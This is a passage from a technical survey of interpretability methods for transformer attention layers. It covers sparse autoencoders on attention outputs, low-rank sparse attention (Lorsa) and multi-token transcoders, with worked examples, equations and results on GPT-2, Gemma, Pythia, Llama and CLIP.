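On average, the raters could interpret 80% of the sampled GPT-2 Small features. The intervals are too wide to rank most layers, but the gap between layer 8 and layers 2 and 4 is larger than sampling error would explain. These percentages count features, so they don't measure how much of a layer's behaviour the interpretable features account for. The raters also knew what kinds of feature they hoped to find, and Kissane and colleagues expect that some features were wrongly judged interpretable and others wrongly judged uninterpretable.

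Gemma-2B's dictionary has the highest L0 but recovers the least loss. This is weak evidence that the method gets worse with model size, because it comes from a single dictionary with only 16,384 features, trained with a different loss function.

Kissane and colleagues recommend reporting the raw losses alongside loss recovered. Averages over ordinary text can also hide failures on a particular task. The layer 0 autoencoder for GPT-2 Small recovers 99% of the loss, yet replacing the layer's head outputs with its reconstruction noticeably weakens the model's preference for the correct name in indirect object identification.

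### Families of features

Three families of features recur across the models. Induction features activate when a particular token should come next because the text is repeating itself. Local context features activate over a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question. High-level context features stay active over most of a text on some subject. All three depend on information from earlier tokens, as expected of an attention layer.

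A local context feature in GELU-2L activates in questions that start with "Which" and raises the score of the question mark. Three heads each explain more than 10% of the variance in its DFA. "Which" source tokens explain more than half of the variance overall, and more than 95% when the feature's activation is above 2. Kissane and colleagues take the involvement of several heads as a sign that such dictionaries could help study attention superposition. But splitting the DFA by head doesn't rule out that the heads are redundant or contribute independently.

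A high-level context feature for text about pets is easier to explain. Its main head attends back to words such as "dog" and "canine" and moves information from them to later positions. Such words account for over 90% of the variance when the feature's activation is above 2. A single head can therefore produce a feature for the subject of a text by collecting related words.

In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues also found feature families they hadn't seen in GELU-2L, although they didn't check every feature of the smaller model. Layer 3 has features for repeated tokens. Layer 9 has succession features, including one that activates after a 16 and promotes 17. Later layers have features that promote a name from earlier in the text, and layer 10 has features that lower the score of a word that has already appeared. These features match types of attention head that researchers already knew,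 which supports the dictionaries but also made the features the easiest to recognise.

A less expected feature in layer 9 promotes "half" in phrases such as "two and a half". This seems to require checking that one token is "and" and that the token before it is a number, which Kissane and colleagues would have expected an MLP to do.

### Testing the "board" feature

The most thorough test concerns an induction feature in GELU-2L. The feature activates on the second occurrence of a token if "board" followed the first, for example on "black" in a text that already contains "blackboard". Kissane and colleagues tested whether it activates only in such cases (specificity) and whether it does so in all of them (sensitivity).

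To test specificity, they compared the feature's activations with a simple rule that detects the pattern in text. Strong activations almost always matched the rule, but many weak ones did not. Some of these were near-matches that the rule was too strict to catch. Others may occur because the dictionary is too small. The model probably has more features than the 16,384 available, and a missing feature can show up as weak activations of several others. Interference between overlapping features would have the same effect.

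To test sensitivity, they searched a million tokens for places where the rule applied but the feature was inactive, and read all 68 that they found. In each one, "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because the text gave stronger grounds for repeating another token. These cases are therefore stronger evidence against the rule than against the feature. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of cases where the rule applied and the feature was active.

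They also tested two other interpretations. If the feature detected repetition in general, it should activate throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it activated only where "board" was due next. If it detected any confident prediction of "board", it should activate after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it did so only when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the prompt.

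The feature's causes and effects also fit the induction interpretation. Head 6 of the layer, a known induction head, explains 94% of the variance in the feature's DFA, and strong activations come almost entirely from earlier "board" tokens. The feature raises the score of "board" more than that of any other output token. When Kissane and colleagues ablated the feature, 82% of the increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

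The same head has many such features. Kissane and colleagues selected the 586 features whose directions lie mostly in its block of $z$. They tested whether each activates where its most promoted token is due to be repeated, and not before that token's first appearance. Of the 586, 450 passed in more than 60% of cases, compared with 3 of 500 control features to which the head contributes little. The family makes up about 5% of the live features in the dictionary.

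One induction head is split into hundreds of features, which is the splitting problem described in the previous section. A set that covers the whole vocabulary would need roughly one feature for each of the 50,000 tokens, three times as many features as this dictionary has.

### Open suites for larger models

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to whole models with up to 9 billion parameters. This Google DeepMind suite contains more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, the generation after Gemma-2B, and its attention SAEs are trained on the concatenated head outputs. Every attention layer of the 2-billion-parameter model has dictionaries with 16,384 and 65,536 features, and the dictionaries for the 9-billion-parameter model have up to 131,072. The suite uses JumpReLU SAEs, and training all of them, including those for MLPs and the residual stream, took over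 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Gemma 2 also normalises the result of the output projection before adding it to the residual stream, so tracing a feature from $z$ to later layers requires freezing this normalisation as well.

Lieberum and colleagues measured how reconstruction error depends on a token's position. For attention SAEs in the middle layer of the larger model, the error starts near zero, rises quickly over the first few tokens and is almost flat after about 100. They suggest attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on. An evaluation on short prompts may therefore underestimate an attention dictionary's error on long ones.

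*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and again trains its attention SAEs on $z$. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page dates the release to December 2025. Each attention layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 features, with a target L0 of 10 or 100. Every dictionary also has a version adapted to the chat model. McDougall and colleagues report interpretability scores only for residual-stream dictionaries, so there is little published evidence on how interpretable the attention features are.

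Other suites use the attention output, including Llama Scope, an open suite for a Llama model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another, for the Qwen3 models.

Results differ between the suites on how well attention SAEs preserve a model's predictions. On Gemma 2, substituting SAE reconstructions for the original activations raised the loss less for attention than for the residual stream, at a similar FVU. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because one attention layer supplies only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in it is a small error overall. On Qwen3, attention SAEs explained the variance well but preserved the model's performance less well than SAEs on MLP outputs or the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* attributes this to relations between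 tokens being more distributed and therefore harder to recover. The suites differ in both models and training, so comparing them does not show what caused the different results.

### One encoder per head

Some researchers have gone back to treating heads separately. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) analyses individual heads of language models and writes each head's output as a weighted sum of features. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, combined separate encoders with a shared decoder. They studied CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space, to find the heads that read text in images. Such text can mislead CLIP into labelling a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is written over the cat.

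Each encoder in their design reads only one head's output, so every feature belongs to a single head. The decoder then predicts the attention output from the 128 largest activations across all heads. No feature can detect a pattern that appears only when several heads' outputs are combined, so the design assumes that half of the attention superposition hypothesis is false.

Liu and colleagues compared it with a single encoder trained on the concatenated head outputs, using the same number of features and the same training data. The single encoder reconstructed better in every layer, with an FVU 17 to 23% lower. But its features were hard to assign to heads, because the dominant head's share of a feature was only 0.10 to 0.14, close to the 0.06 to 0.08 expected by chance. The "board" feature, by contrast, comes almost entirely from one head, although the two measures aren't identical.

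The single encoder reconstructs better, as one would expect if some features really do extend over several heads. But a joint encoder can also use fewer features by merging heads that merely respond to the same images. Liu and colleagues favour the view that joint training creates the mixing, and note that the outputs of heads in CLIP's last layers are nearly uncorrelated.

Whether separate encoders help depends on the task. Liu and colleagues ranked heads by the similarity of the images that activate their features, since a feature for written text activates on images with little else in common. They then compared the ranking with the effect of suppressing each head. In the smaller of two CLIP models, the correlation was 0.71 with separate encoders and 0.49 with the single encoder. In the larger model, it was 0.40 and 0.12. When they instead scored features by their dependence on image regions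 with text, the two designs did about equally well. A gradient-based ranking that uses no dictionary did slightly better than either on that second test.

### Attention features in attribution graphs

Anthropic's interpretability team tried SAEs on attention outputs as part of a larger method. Jermyn and colleagues reported in 2025 that the features were broadly interpretable and included the familiar induction and succession features. The team added these features to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence each other on a single prompt. Its earlier graphs used only cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries that predict MLP outputs. A link between two features in those earlier graphs sums every possible path through the attention heads in between, so it does not show where attention moved the information.

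With attention features in the graph, a reader can see the layer and token where each movement happened and look up what the feature responds to. Jermyn and colleagues found this moderately useful, but less than they had expected. The attention features were often similar to features already in the graph, or easy to guess from them. Dictionaries that spanned several layers gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity and made the graphs somewhat simpler.

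Attention output SAEs are convenient to train because they need the activations of only one token at a time. For the same reason, a feature activates only at the destination token, so an analyst has to use DFA on each prompt to find where the information came from.

These SAEs also can't explain how attention patterns form, because the heads have already applied their patterns before the SAE receives its input. For instance, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, a feature may show that the layer moved the content of one option to the end of the prompt. But Jermyn and colleagues point out that the interesting part is how the model selects which option to attend to.

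## Low-rank sparse attention as a replacement for the layer

A decomposition needs its own queries and keys to explain where a layer attends. Two groups have therefore trained a second attention layer, with many more heads than the original, to produce the same output from the same input. The new heads are simpler than the original ones and serve as the units of explanation.

### Anthropic's wide replacement layer

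Anthropic's interpretability team tried this approach first, in work that Jermyn and colleagues reported in 2025. The team trained the new layer to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original layer's, plus a penalty on heads with high-rank QK and OV circuits. Some versions also had a penalty that made the attention patterns sparse. The team hoped to answer most of its questions about attention in one go, including how many dimensions an attention unit has and how attention patterns form.

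The team compared many penalties and settled on one with the theoretical properties it wanted. For each head $h$, the penalty multiplies the sizes of the two circuits and raises the product to a power:

$$\Bigl(\lVert W_{QK}^h \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV}^h \rVert_*\Bigr)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1.$$

Size here means the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the matrix acts along one of a set of perpendicular directions, so a matrix that acts with strength 1 along four directions and 0 along the rest has a nuclear norm of 4.

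The limits on $\beta$ can be explained with two independent skip-trigrams, each of which needs one direction of strength 1 in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. If each has its own head, the total penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. If they share a head, both nuclear norms are 2 and the penalty is $4^\beta$, which is about 2.8 when $\beta$ is 3/4. Separate heads have the lower penalty whenever $\beta$ is above 1/2.

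An induction head that matches tokens along four directions and moves information along four others has a penalty of $(4 \cdot 4)^{3/4} = 8$ as a single head. Splitting the information among four heads would leave each with a one-dimensional OV circuit, but each would still need the whole four-dimensional match, so the total penalty would rise to $4 \cdot 4^{3/4}$, or about 11.3. The single head has the lower penalty whenever $\beta$ is below 1. The penalty therefore separates unrelated rules without breaking up an operation that is inherently multidimensional.

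Calculating nuclear norms directly takes a lot of compute. However, the QK and OV matrices are each a product of two smaller matrices, and penalising the squared entries of those smaller matrices leads to the same minimum. The team could therefore use this substitute, which takes much less compute.

In the trained layers, Jermyn and colleagues found heads that implemented specific skip-trigrams and others that appeared to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, most likely, they think, because they had not optimised the training well. They found it hard to scale the layer efficiently to large numbers of heads, and they had to choose among several loss functions, each with its own settings, without a clear measure of which result was best. They set the approach aside for simpler experiments that each isolated one aspect of the problem. They still thought it could probably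 work, though not easily, and did not rule out returning to it.

### The parts of a Lorsa head

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) has the same aim but fewer settings to tune. He and colleagues released it as a preprint in April 2025 and published a revised version at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Lorsa fixes the rank of each circuit in advance, whereas with Anthropic's penalty the ranks are set during training. It controls sparsity by keeping a fixed number of heads per token.

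A Lorsa head has a one-dimensional OV circuit, which reads a single number from each source token using a vector $w_v$ and writes along a single direction $w_o$. An original head in GPT-2 Small can read and write up to 64 dimensions. He and colleagues chose one dimension because they assume that a feature with a single meaning corresponds to a single direction. This choice is awkward for induction, because Lorsa has to divide a general induction operation among many heads, whereas Anthropic's penalty would keep it in one.

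The QK circuit stays as wide as in the original model, since narrower ones performed badly. A separate full-width QK circuit for each of several thousand heads would take a great many parameters, so groups of Lorsa heads share one. Write $g(m)$ for the group that contains head $m$. With $x_j$ now standing for the normalised residual stream that the layer receives at position $j$, the head's activation at position $i$ is

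$$z_i^m = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{g(m)} \,\bigl(w_v^m \cdot x_j\bigr).$$

The pattern $A^{g(m)}$ comes from the group's own queries and keys through the usual softmax. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, Lorsa applies the same rotations. It then keeps only the $K$ heads with the largest activations at each position, a set written $S_i$ here, and adds up what they write:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{m \in S_i} z_i^m \, w_o^m.$$

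Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}_i$ and the original layer's attention output. A ReLU prevents negative activations but makes almost no difference, because the largest activations are nearly always positive.

He and colleagues also rescale each $w_o$ to length 1 and multiply the corresponding $w_v$ by the original length of $w_o$. This leaves the head's output unchanged but makes the activation equal to the length of the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, so the activations of different heads are on the same scale.

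### Splitting an activation by source token

Suppose a Lorsa head has the attention pattern $(0.1, 0.7, 0.2)$ over three source tokens and reads the values $(0, 3, 1)$ from them. Its activation is

$$0.1 \cdot 0 + 0.7 \cdot 3 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = 2.3.$$

If this activation is among the $K$ largest at that position, the head adds $2.3\,w_o$ to the residual stream. Otherwise it adds nothing. The three terms of the sum are 0, 2.1 and 0.2, which He and colleagues call the head's z pattern. About 91% of the activation comes from the second token. The first token receives a tenth of the attention but contributes nothing, because the head's value there is zero.

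The z pattern can differ greatly from the attention pattern. If the same head put 0.9 of its attention on the first token, 0.07 on the second and 0.03 on the third, its activation would fall to 0.24, with 0.21 of that still coming from the second token. Judging by the attention weights alone, a reader could mistake this for an attention sink, but the z pattern would show that most of the activation comes from the second token.

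Direct feature attribution gives a similar split for an SAE feature, but it has to go through the original heads, whose shares can change from prompt to prompt. A Lorsa head has one attention pattern of its own, so its z pattern needs no further split by head. Both methods take the attention weights as given, so a researcher who wants to know why the weight on the second token was 0.7 has to analyse the group's queries and keys.

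Anyone can now view z patterns on the website Neuronpedia, which hosts Lorsa heads for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, as part of a replacement model that also covers the MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the pages for individual heads, where hovering over a token that strongly activates the head shows a z pattern. The set on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* page has about 16,000 heads per layer, of which 64 are active on each token.

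### Sizes and training

He and colleagues trained a Lorsa module for every layer of two open models, Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). They used 800 million tokens of text.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Independent QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads per QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
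| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Training time per layer on an A100 processor | about 2 hours | about 24 hours |

About 1% of the Lorsa heads are active on any token in Pythia and 0.4% in Llama. By default, the number of heads that share a QK circuit equals the circuit's width, so each head's share of the query and key parameters is as large as its own $w_v$ and $w_o$ combined. In total, a Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as an ordinary attention layer of the same width. Llama's own attention layers have fewer parameters than an ordinary layer because several heads share keys and values. Lorsa doesn't use this form of sharing, so the ratio for Llama is closer to 13.

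Lorsa is also more awkward to train than an SAE, because it needs whole sequences and has to keep their attention patterns in memory. OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that develops the method, warns about this in its documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*. It also advises users to copy the original model's positional settings exactly, because wrong settings make the attention patterns harder to learn.

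### How much the queries and keys can shrink

Ideally, each Lorsa head would have its own small QK circuit, which a person could understand separately from the rest. He and colleagues tested narrower QK circuits on Pythia-160M, with texts of 256 and 1,024 tokens. They held the number of parameters per head constant, so fewer heads had to share each circuit as the circuits got narrower. Reconstruction became much worse below a width of 64, the width of Pythia's original heads, even though there were more circuits.

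One possible reason is that choosing where to attend takes many dimensions. He and colleagues give the example of an induction head, whose keys have to represent "the previous token is X" for many different values of X. A head with a one-dimensional QK circuit could compare only one such quantity. But the singular values of the trained QK circuits suggest that different units need different numbers of dimensions, and Lorsa gives them all the same number.

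Another experiment varied the number of independent QK circuits. Moderate sharing reduced accuracy only slightly and saved many parameters, but results deteriorated sharply when there were fewer circuits than original heads. Pythia therefore needs at least 12 circuits per layer, each at least 64 wide. These are the dimensions of the original layer, so Lorsa simplifies what the heads move but not how they compute where to attend.

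He and colleagues also tested whether Lorsa could simply reuse the original queries and keys. They measured the FVU with three starting points:

| QK weights | FVU |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and fixed | 12.4% |

Fixing the weights gives the worst result, which He and colleagues take as a sign that Lorsa learns something the original queries and keys do not contain. But Lorsa explains 87.6% of the variance with only the original attention patterns, and learning new ones removes only about a tenth of the remaining error, so most of the reconstruction doesn't depend on finding better patterns than the model's own.

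Starting from the original weights makes almost no difference to the FVU in this table, yet OpenMOSS now strongly recommends it for values and outputs as well as for queries and keys. The recommendation fits later results in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, where Wang and colleagues started each group of Lorsa heads in the directions that the corresponding original head uses and copied that head's queries and keys. This left far fewer parameters unused and improved reconstruction. Copying queries and keys alone had gained only 0.1 percentage points, so the improvement probably came mostly from the starting directions, although Wang and colleagues made both changes together.

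### Comparing Lorsa with sparse autoencoders

He et al. compared the two methods on layer 3 of Pythia-160M, varying the number of parameters and the number of active units. Both methods improved similarly as these numbers increased, but the SAE had a lower error at every matched setting. The SAE also had a lower error across the layers of both models, and the two methods tended to reconstruct the same layers badly.

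The comparison favours the SAE because it receives the vector it has to reconstruct. A large enough SAE could copy the attention output almost perfectly without representing anything about attention. Lorsa receives only the layer's input, so it has to compute where to attend and what to move to produce the same vector. The SAE also has about twice as many units at equal parameter counts, because an SAE feature needs only one vector to read and another to write, while a Lorsa head also needs its share of the query and key parameters. For both reasons, the SAE's lower error is not evidence that its features match the layer's operations better.

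To compare the interpretability of Lorsa heads and SAE features, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight texts that strongly activated a head or feature and had it write a one-sentence explanation. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict the activation on each token of other texts, on a scale from 0 to 10. A good explanation should lead to accurate predictions. Four of these texts activated the head or feature strongly, and four were random samples, which tested whether the explanation worked beyond the strongest cases.

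A second version of the test covered where information comes from. GPT-4o saw how much each source token contributed to the unit's activation at a marked destination token, then had to predict these contributions in new texts. The contributions were z patterns for Lorsa and came from direct feature attribution for SAEs.

On Pythia-160M, with 100 heads or features in each sample, Lorsa scored significantly better in 6 comparisons and significantly worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. A 6 to 3 split could easily arise by chance if the methods were equally good, so the result supports parity but not an advantage for Lorsa. Parity is still a useful finding because Lorsa's heads have a harder task and contain their own attention mechanism.

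Lorsa's scores fell in deeper layers. Its heads there may have several meanings, or the prompts may be poorly suited to heads that depend on distant tokens. A one-sentence explanation also has to cover both the tokens a head attends from and those it attends to. Neither version of the test checks the queries and keys directly. GPT-4o could predict that a head attends from a verb to its subject without explaining how the head finds the subject.

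### Arithmetic heads

Besides cleaner versions of known types such as induction and successor heads, He and colleagues found behaviours that nobody had described at the level of individual attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, many Lorsa heads help with arithmetic by fetching numbers with certain properties. The researchers studied them with an operand plot, which shows a head's activation for every pair of numbers on a 100 by 100 grid. For the prompt "36 + 62 =", they describe six heads in layers 15 and 16:

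| Lorsa head | Condition in the operand plot | Description from z patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 16.20791 | First number from 27 to 43 | Numbers near 30 |
| 16.20931 | First number ends in 4, 5 or 6 | Numbers ending in 4 or 6 |
| 16.20947 | First number ends in 6, 7 or 8 | Numbers ending in 7, sometimes 6 |
| 15.3646 | Second number ends in 2 | Numbers ending in 2 |
| 15.3813 | Second number from 55 to 99 | Numbers from 50 to 99 |
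| 15.4001 | Second number from 38 to 63 | Numbers near 50 |

Together, the six heads leave only one possibility for each number, though no single head identifies either. The two conditions on the last digit of the first number overlap only at 6, and the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6 is 36. The ranges for the second number overlap from 55 to 63, where only 62 ends in 2. The operand plots show that the six heads carry enough information to recover both numbers. They record only when each head is active, so they do not establish that later layers combine the conditions in this way.

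The operand plots for each head use artificial sums, while the z patterns come from the texts that activate the head most. The two descriptions agree well, though not perfectly. For example, one head responds to sums whose first number ends in 4, 5 or 6, but its z patterns suggested only 4 and 6.

Some of these heads also work outside addition. Head 15.3646 responds in addition when the second number ends in 2, in subtraction when the smaller number does, and in division when the second number is 2. In multiplication, it responds when the second number is 2 or 12. Head 15.3648 has a similar role for numbers ending in 4, and one of the texts that activate it most strongly is about a football team playing in a 4-4-2 formation. Other heads have no apparent role in addition or subtraction. One of them, head 15.2945, responds in multiplication and division when the second number is 7, 11 or a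 multiple of either.

The changing conditions make it harder to treat each head as an elementary operation. "Fetch a number ending in 2" describes head 15.3646 well on addition problems but is too broad for division. The head's simple output may depend on complicated selection in the QK circuit, or the head may still combine several units.

He et al. note that SAEs trained on the same model contain features that activate under very similar conditions. This agreement makes it less likely that the conditions are artefacts of Lorsa's architecture. It also means an SAE would have been enough to discover them, although the Lorsa head includes its own mechanism for finding the number.

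### Topic heads and subtoken induction

In another group of Llama heads, all later tokens in a sentence attend to words about one subject. One head collects information from words connected with presidents, and others respond to alcohol addiction, instructions for taking medicine or terms of service. Based on this attention behaviour, He and colleagues hypothesise that these heads keep the topic available so that later predictions use suitable words and sentence structures.

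These heads resemble the SAE feature for text about pets, but Lorsa makes it easier to see how information moves because each head contains the reading direction, the attention pattern and the output. Without that information, an SAE feature that stays active over a whole passage might look like a property of every token in it.

The revised paper adds what He and colleagues call subtoken induction heads, which work with characters inside tokens. A tokeniser may treat " Marion", with the space in front, as one token and later split the same name into "M" and "arion". A subtoken induction head predicts "arion" after "M".

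An ordinary induction head could not make this prediction by matching tokens, because the token "M" never appeared earlier. The model has to use the fact that " Marion" begins with M, then predict the rest of the name as a different token. This spelling information isn't visible in the sequence of tokens, so a researcher who looked only for repeated tokens would miss the behaviour.

Each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, so the head that promotes "arion" cannot complete every split name. If the model has a general mechanism for completing split names, Lorsa has to divide it among many heads, as it does with ordinary induction.

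### Whether a group is just an ordinary head

Sharing QK circuits raises an objection to the whole design. All the heads in a group have the same attention pattern, so they all read from the same weighted average of the residual stream. Write that average as $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} x_j$. A Lorsa head's activation is then $w_v^m \cdot r_i$, and if every head in the group were active, the group would write

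$$\sum_m w_o^m \,\bigl(w_v^m \cdot r_i\bigr).$$

An ordinary head writes $W_{OV}\, r_i$. Any OV matrix of rank 64 is a sum of 64 rank-one matrices, so 64 Lorsa heads with the same attention pattern could reproduce an ordinary Pythia head exactly. Lorsa can therefore be viewed as a layer of 96 ordinary heads that keeps only some of their output dimensions at each token.

He and colleagues accept the comparison. They describe a group as structurally similar to an original head with a sparsity constraint on each output dimension, and they list the shared circuits as a significant limitation. They reply that the individual heads are still interpretable in practice and that Lorsa doesn't merely copy the original QK weights. Lorsa also has eight times as many QK circuits as the original layers have heads, which could let it separate attention patterns that one original head combines.

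The individual z patterns do support treating heads in a group as distinct. Suppose the attention pattern is again $(0.1, 0.7, 0.2)$ and another head in the group has values $(6, 0, 1)$. Its activation is $0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8$, and three quarters of that comes from the first token. The head with values $(0, 3, 1)$ gets almost all of its activation from the second token. The two heads can therefore move unrelated information from different tokens, even though their attention weights are identical.

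But they still compete for attention. Suppose the text gains a fourth token that is relevant only to the second head, and the shared QK circuit gives it half the attention. The weights on the other three tokens halve, and if the first head reads zero from the new token, its activation drops from 2.3 to 1.15 even though nothing relevant to it has changed. Lorsa was supposed to remove this kind of interference between units. The interference can also mislead an analysis of the QK circuit, because a property of the text that attracts attention for its relevance to the second head will appear to influence the first.

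More QK circuits reduce this problem but require more parameters. As a starting point, OpenMOSS suggests multiplying the original number of heads by the dictionary's expansion factor to get the number of QK circuits, but it allows any smaller number down to the original head count. Its example configuration for Qwen3-1.7B uses the minimum, 16 QK circuits for 65,536 one-dimensional heads, so 4,096 heads share each circuit. The suggested starting point would be 512 circuits with 128 heads each, which would increase the module's size from about 277 million parameters to 537 million.

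The objection is much stronger in the smaller configuration, because each group starts with the weights of an original head and there are no extra QK circuits to separate that head's different attention patterns. The module can still reveal the different kinds of information that one pattern moves, but it has much less room to learn a better set of patterns.

Even with plenty of QK circuits, a Lorsa head cannot have negative attention weights, because it uses a softmax. In the earlier example, two original heads together subtract one token's value from another's, with the combined pattern $(0, 0.5, -0.5)$. No single Lorsa head can represent that operation if it reads the same quantity from both tokens. Lorsa could copy the two original heads, including the large contributions from token 1 that cancel. Or it could use one head that attends to token 2 and another that attends to token 3 and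 writes with the opposite sign.

The second solution is easier to understand, and training may favour it because it can use fewer of the $K$ active heads. With the values 5, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, the head for token 3 has an activation of zero, so only one of the two heads counts towards $K$, whereas copying the original pair uses two. But the second solution still splits one subtraction between two heads, and a researcher would have to recognise that they belong together.

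## Multi-token transcoders and dictionaries of value vectors

A multi-token transcoder (MTC) can use a single feature to represent the subtraction that Lorsa has to split between two heads. Each feature uses its own weighted sum of the original heads' attention patterns, and the weights can be negative. Anthropic's interpretability team turned to this design after setting aside its wide replacement layer, and Jermyn and colleagues described it in April 2025. Because an MTC reuses the original attention patterns instead of learning queries and keys, it has far fewer parameters to train, but it doesn't show why a head attends where it does.

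### From source token to destination token

An MTC receives the residual stream at every token of a text and predicts the attention output at every token. It does so in three steps. First, an encoder computes the activation of each feature $k$ at each source token $j$, much as a sparse autoencoder would:

$$f_k(x_j) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_k \cdot x_j + b_k).$$

The second step moves this activation to later tokens. Each feature has a head loading vector, with one learned entry $\ell_{kh}$ per original head. The entries are the same for every text, while the attention patterns $A^h$ come from running the original layer on the text at hand. Together they give the feature its own pattern,

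$$B_{ij}^k = \sum_h \ell_{kh}\, A_{ij}^h + \ell_{k0}\, I_{ij},$$

where $I$ is an extra pattern that puts a weight of 1 on the current token and 0 on all others. Finally, a decoder adds up what has arrived at the destination token $i$ and writes it along one direction per feature:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \Bigl(\sum_{j \le i} B_{ij}^k\, f_k(x_j)\Bigr)\, d_k + b.$$

The two heads in the earlier example have the patterns $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. A feature with loadings of 1 and −1 on these heads has the pattern $(0, 0.5, -0.5)$. If its activations at the three source tokens are 5, 1 and 0, the destination receives 0.5, and the first token contributes nothing. The large contributions that cancelled between the two heads no longer appear.

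Jermyn and colleagues also trained MTCs to predict the residual stream after the whole transformer layer, including its MLP. The extra pattern $I$ matters most for this target. A feature that loads only on $I$ acts only at its own token, like an MLP feature. Other features can move information between tokens and perform MLP-like computation in one step, which could make circuits simpler to describe.

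In a layer with 12 heads, every feature would use a mixture of the same 13 patterns, however large the dictionary. The mixing happens after the softmax, so if two units competed for attention inside an original head, an MTC can't recover the pattern that either would have had without the other.

### The loss

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus two penalties. With $p_k(x_j)$ for the pre-activation, the loss is

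$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j,k} \max(p_k(x_j), 0) + \mu \sum_{j,k} \max(-p_k(x_j), 0).$$

The first penalty is the usual L1 penalty on activations. The second, much smaller one prevents dead features. A ReLU feature whose pre-activation is negative on every token gets no gradient from the rest of the loss, so it would stay dead. The second penalty pushes its pre-activations up until it starts to activate.

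The ratio of the two penalties roughly sets how often features activate. Suppose a feature is active on a share $\rho$ of tokens, and training lowers its bias slightly. The first penalty falls in proportion to $\lambda\rho$ and the second rises in proportion to $\mu(1-\rho)$. The two changes balance when $\mu/\lambda = \rho/(1-\rho)$, so for a feature active on one token in 10,000, $\mu$ should be about a ten-thousandth of $\lambda$. The balance is only approximate because the reconstruction error also affects the bias.

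To save compute, the MTC moves only a limited number of features, those with the largest total activation over a text. Technically, this lets later tokens influence which features are available at earlier ones. Jermyn and colleagues set the limit high enough that it excluded active features only early in training.

### Features in an 18-layer model

Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. They describe the results as preliminary, like something a colleague might share "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". They judged the features by looking at examples and do not report what fraction they could interpret.

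Many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first place where a repeating pattern in code breaks. Another follows negative sentiment that the text is about to reverse. It writes a positive value until the reversal and a negative value afterwards. Activations at the source can't be negative, so the change of sign must come from the mixed attention pattern.

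Negative weights also let a feature detect change. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that features with positive attention to the current token and negative attention to the previous one, which are common, might work like edge detectors in image processing. If such a feature has source activations of 0, 0, 3, 3 and 0 on five successive tokens and weights of 1 and −1, it writes 0, 0, 3, 0 and −3. The output is nonzero only where the property begins and just after it ends.

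The MTCs that predicted the whole layer had many features that attend only to the current token, as expected if these features replace the MLP's computation. The MTCs that predicted only the attention output had far fewer such features, but still had some, so attention heads also appear to do some computation that doesn't move information between tokens.

Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer MTC features to those of SAEs trained on attention outputs, because an MTC feature has a fixed set of heads and a researcher can see its activations at both the source and the destination.

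### One head against many

To test whether features need several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs that keep only the top entry of each head loading vector, so that a single original head moves each feature. At equal reconstruction error, these single-head MTCs usually had two to four times the L0. Their features also looked worse, because they attended much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated or that didn't fit the pattern in most of a feature's other examples.

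This comparison measures how sparse a description can be, since single-head features could reproduce the layer exactly if sparsity did not matter. In GPT-2 Small, 64 directions are enough to describe everything a head moves, and a ReLU encoder needs two features per direction, one for each sign. With 12 heads, that is 1,536 features. They could match the attention output exactly if the encoder read the normalised residual stream, but half of them, 768, would be active on almost every token.

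We would expect a single-head MTC to have a higher L0 if units extend over several heads. Suppose three heads with different patterns each carry part of the same information. A full MTC can describe this with one feature that loads on all three, while a single-head MTC needs three features. The L0 would triple, whether or not those heads also take part in other units. The result supports the claim that units are spread across heads, but it doesn't establish that a layer has more units than heads. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for the second case and note that it might not hold in general.

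Training could also account for part of the gap. In a single-head MTC, a feature that settles on the wrong head early may be hard to move to another, because the entries for the other heads have no effect on its output. The full MTC doesn't have this problem. Some of the features that attended between unrelated tokens may have been stuck on the wrong head.

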